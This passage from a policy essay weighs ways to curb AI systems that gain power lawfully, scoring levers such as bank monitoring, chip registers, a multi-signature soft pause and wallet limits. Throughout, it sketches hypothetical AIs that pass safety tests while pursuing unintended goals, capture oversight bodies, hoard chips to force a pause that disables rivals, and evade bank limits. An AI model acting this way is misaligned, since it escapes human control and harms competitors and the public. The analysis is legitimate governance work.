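Lawful accumulation is difficult for both approaches to address. Defensive technology would have to let people refuse a good offer without losing much, and local supplies and alternative software only partly achieve this. Hunting for threats depends on recognising them, and the example firm looks harmless even to its own founder. Kokotajlo's approach would narrow the search, because officials would need to examine the few most capable models instead of a million companies. But a model could pass every safety test its developer knew and still direct money towards goals nobody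 intended.

Kokotajlo would like countries to govern advanced AI together, with about as much central power as the UN Security Council, rather than have a single dominant state do the hunting. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that a binding treaty is unlikely without reform because any of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution. A treaty could use different voting rules, but the United States and China would both have to accept them.

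### Scoring the levers

Buterin's objections suggest four tests for any lever: who holds the power, whether states can exempt themselves, how far it reaches ordinary people and small businesses, and whether a powerful AI could capture it by influencing the people in charge or controlling the software they rely on. A high rating in the table means the lever is bad for d/acc's aims. The ratings are judgements and do not measure how well a lever works.

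| Lever | Who holds the power | State exemption | Reach to small users | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank identity checks and monitoring | Banks and financial intelligence units | High | High | Medium; high if one body pools the records |
| Agent identities and logs | Banks and whoever keeps the register | High | Medium | Medium |
| Chip register and cloud customer checks | Government officials and cloud companies | High | Low | Medium |
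| Soft pause | Three international bodies | Low | Low until someone starts a pause | Medium |
| Register of owners, with shutdown tests | Company registrars | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Special rules for AI-run companies | Legislatures and courts | Medium | Low | High |
| Competition law | Competition authorities and courts | High | Low | Medium |
| Progressive charge on capital | Tax offices | High | Low for payment, high for disclosure | High |
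| Liability and compulsory insurance | Courts, victims and insurers | High | Medium | Low |
| Wallet limits and monthly renewals | Each bank, wallet provider or cloud company | Medium | Low | Low |
| Separate agent economy | Whoever runs the exchange points | Medium | Medium | High |
| Proofs of origin | Whoever curates the list | Medium | Low | Medium |

States can exempt themselves from most of these because they write the rules. Buterin expects them to exempt their armed forces and the companies that work closely with those forces. That would give an AI on the lawful route a reason to seek defence contracts. If the example firm's invoicing program won a military customer, the firm might gain an exemption as well as the income.

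A decentralist would object that bank monitoring makes millions of people identify themselves so that officials can catch a few criminals, and that looking for AI would give banks a reason to ask for even more information. Someone mainly concerned with security would answer that banks already hold the records, so letting examiners look at large companies would not harm small customers. The security case is good for examining one large company at a time, but much weaker for a pooled database, which would let officials search everyone and would give an AI that captured it a list of every rival, critic and possible front.

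The security side has the better argument on privacy for chip registers, because a register records machines and tenants, which reveals far less about a person than payment records do. A decentralist can reply that thresholds low enough to keep up with better chips will reach university departments and startups. That is a real drawback, but telling an official that a laboratory rents 23 chips is a small intrusion compared with handing over its bank statements. The exemption for states is harder to defend. Buterin would rather limit everyone equally than let one country restrict its rivals. A security official might accept an unequal register as a start, since the AI in question is running a business rather than an army.

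**The soft pause.** This lever does best on state exemptions because the signatures cannot be used to favour one device over another. Its capture rating is more debatable. If an AI had an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each of the three bodies, it would have a 0.1 per cent chance of capturing all three, which it would need to do to prevent a pause. But it would have a 27 per cent chance of capturing at least one, which would be enough to start a pause because every body has to sign. An AI that had hoarded chips made before the scheme began could use a pause to disable its competitors and the people trying to stop it.

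Requiring only two signatures out of three would make the chance of an unnecessary pause and the chance of a missed one both 2.8 per cent. A security planner might still prefer three, because an unnecessary pause does less harm than a missed one, while a decentralist might prefer two, so that no single body could threaten to shut down the world's computing by refusing to sign.

**Registers of owners.** Small businesses would have to report who controls them, and a public register might expose their owners to criminals. A decentralist could suggest that a company prove that some passport holder had passed its shutdown test, without naming her. The security objection is that a court has to know whom to summon, or the threat of prison means nothing. A register could store the name encrypted and require several courts to unlock it together. This would be a government back door, which Buterin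 calls risky, though splitting the key among courts would reduce the danger.

**Taxes.** A tax office could collect a flat charge from every account without knowing who owned it or what else they had. That would protect privacy, but at 4 per cent it would hurt small savers and barely slow an AI that doubled its money every year. A progressive charge would spare small savers, but the tax office would have to add up what each owner had, including those who turned out to owe nothing. The decentralist case therefore supports a flat charge or none, while the security case supports a progressive one. Both charges have a high capture rating because a government can come to depend on the revenue.

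**Competition law.** Decentralists have more reason to like this lever than any other, because authorities use it to break up concentrated power and courts can overrule them. They might still worry that governments protect favoured national companies. A security specialist might worry that splitting up a leading AI developer would leave more companies to watch. Kokotajlo's wish for several companies close to the frontier would favour a split, provided that at least one has an aligned AI. An AI could also file complaints to tie up its rivals, so the capture rating is medium, not low.

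**Liability and wallet limits.** Both have low capture ratings because many separate people apply them. But Buterin himself warns against imposing liability everywhere, because fear of lawsuits can keep "the little guy" from taking part in innovation. A rich AI could also afford better lawyers than its critics.

Wallet limits look best to a decentralist, since each company sets its own and a customer who dislikes them can leave. But an AI can leave too, and it doesn't need to capture a bank that it can replace with Conway Cloud and a private wallet. If nearly all banks and cloud companies applied the same limits, the AI would have few places to go, and so would a person wrongly taken for its front. The low ratings for reach and capture therefore hold only while the limits are easy to escape. A right to appeal to a human and a ban on companies sharing lists of refused customers would protect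 people better, but the ban would also help an AI that went from one bank to the next.
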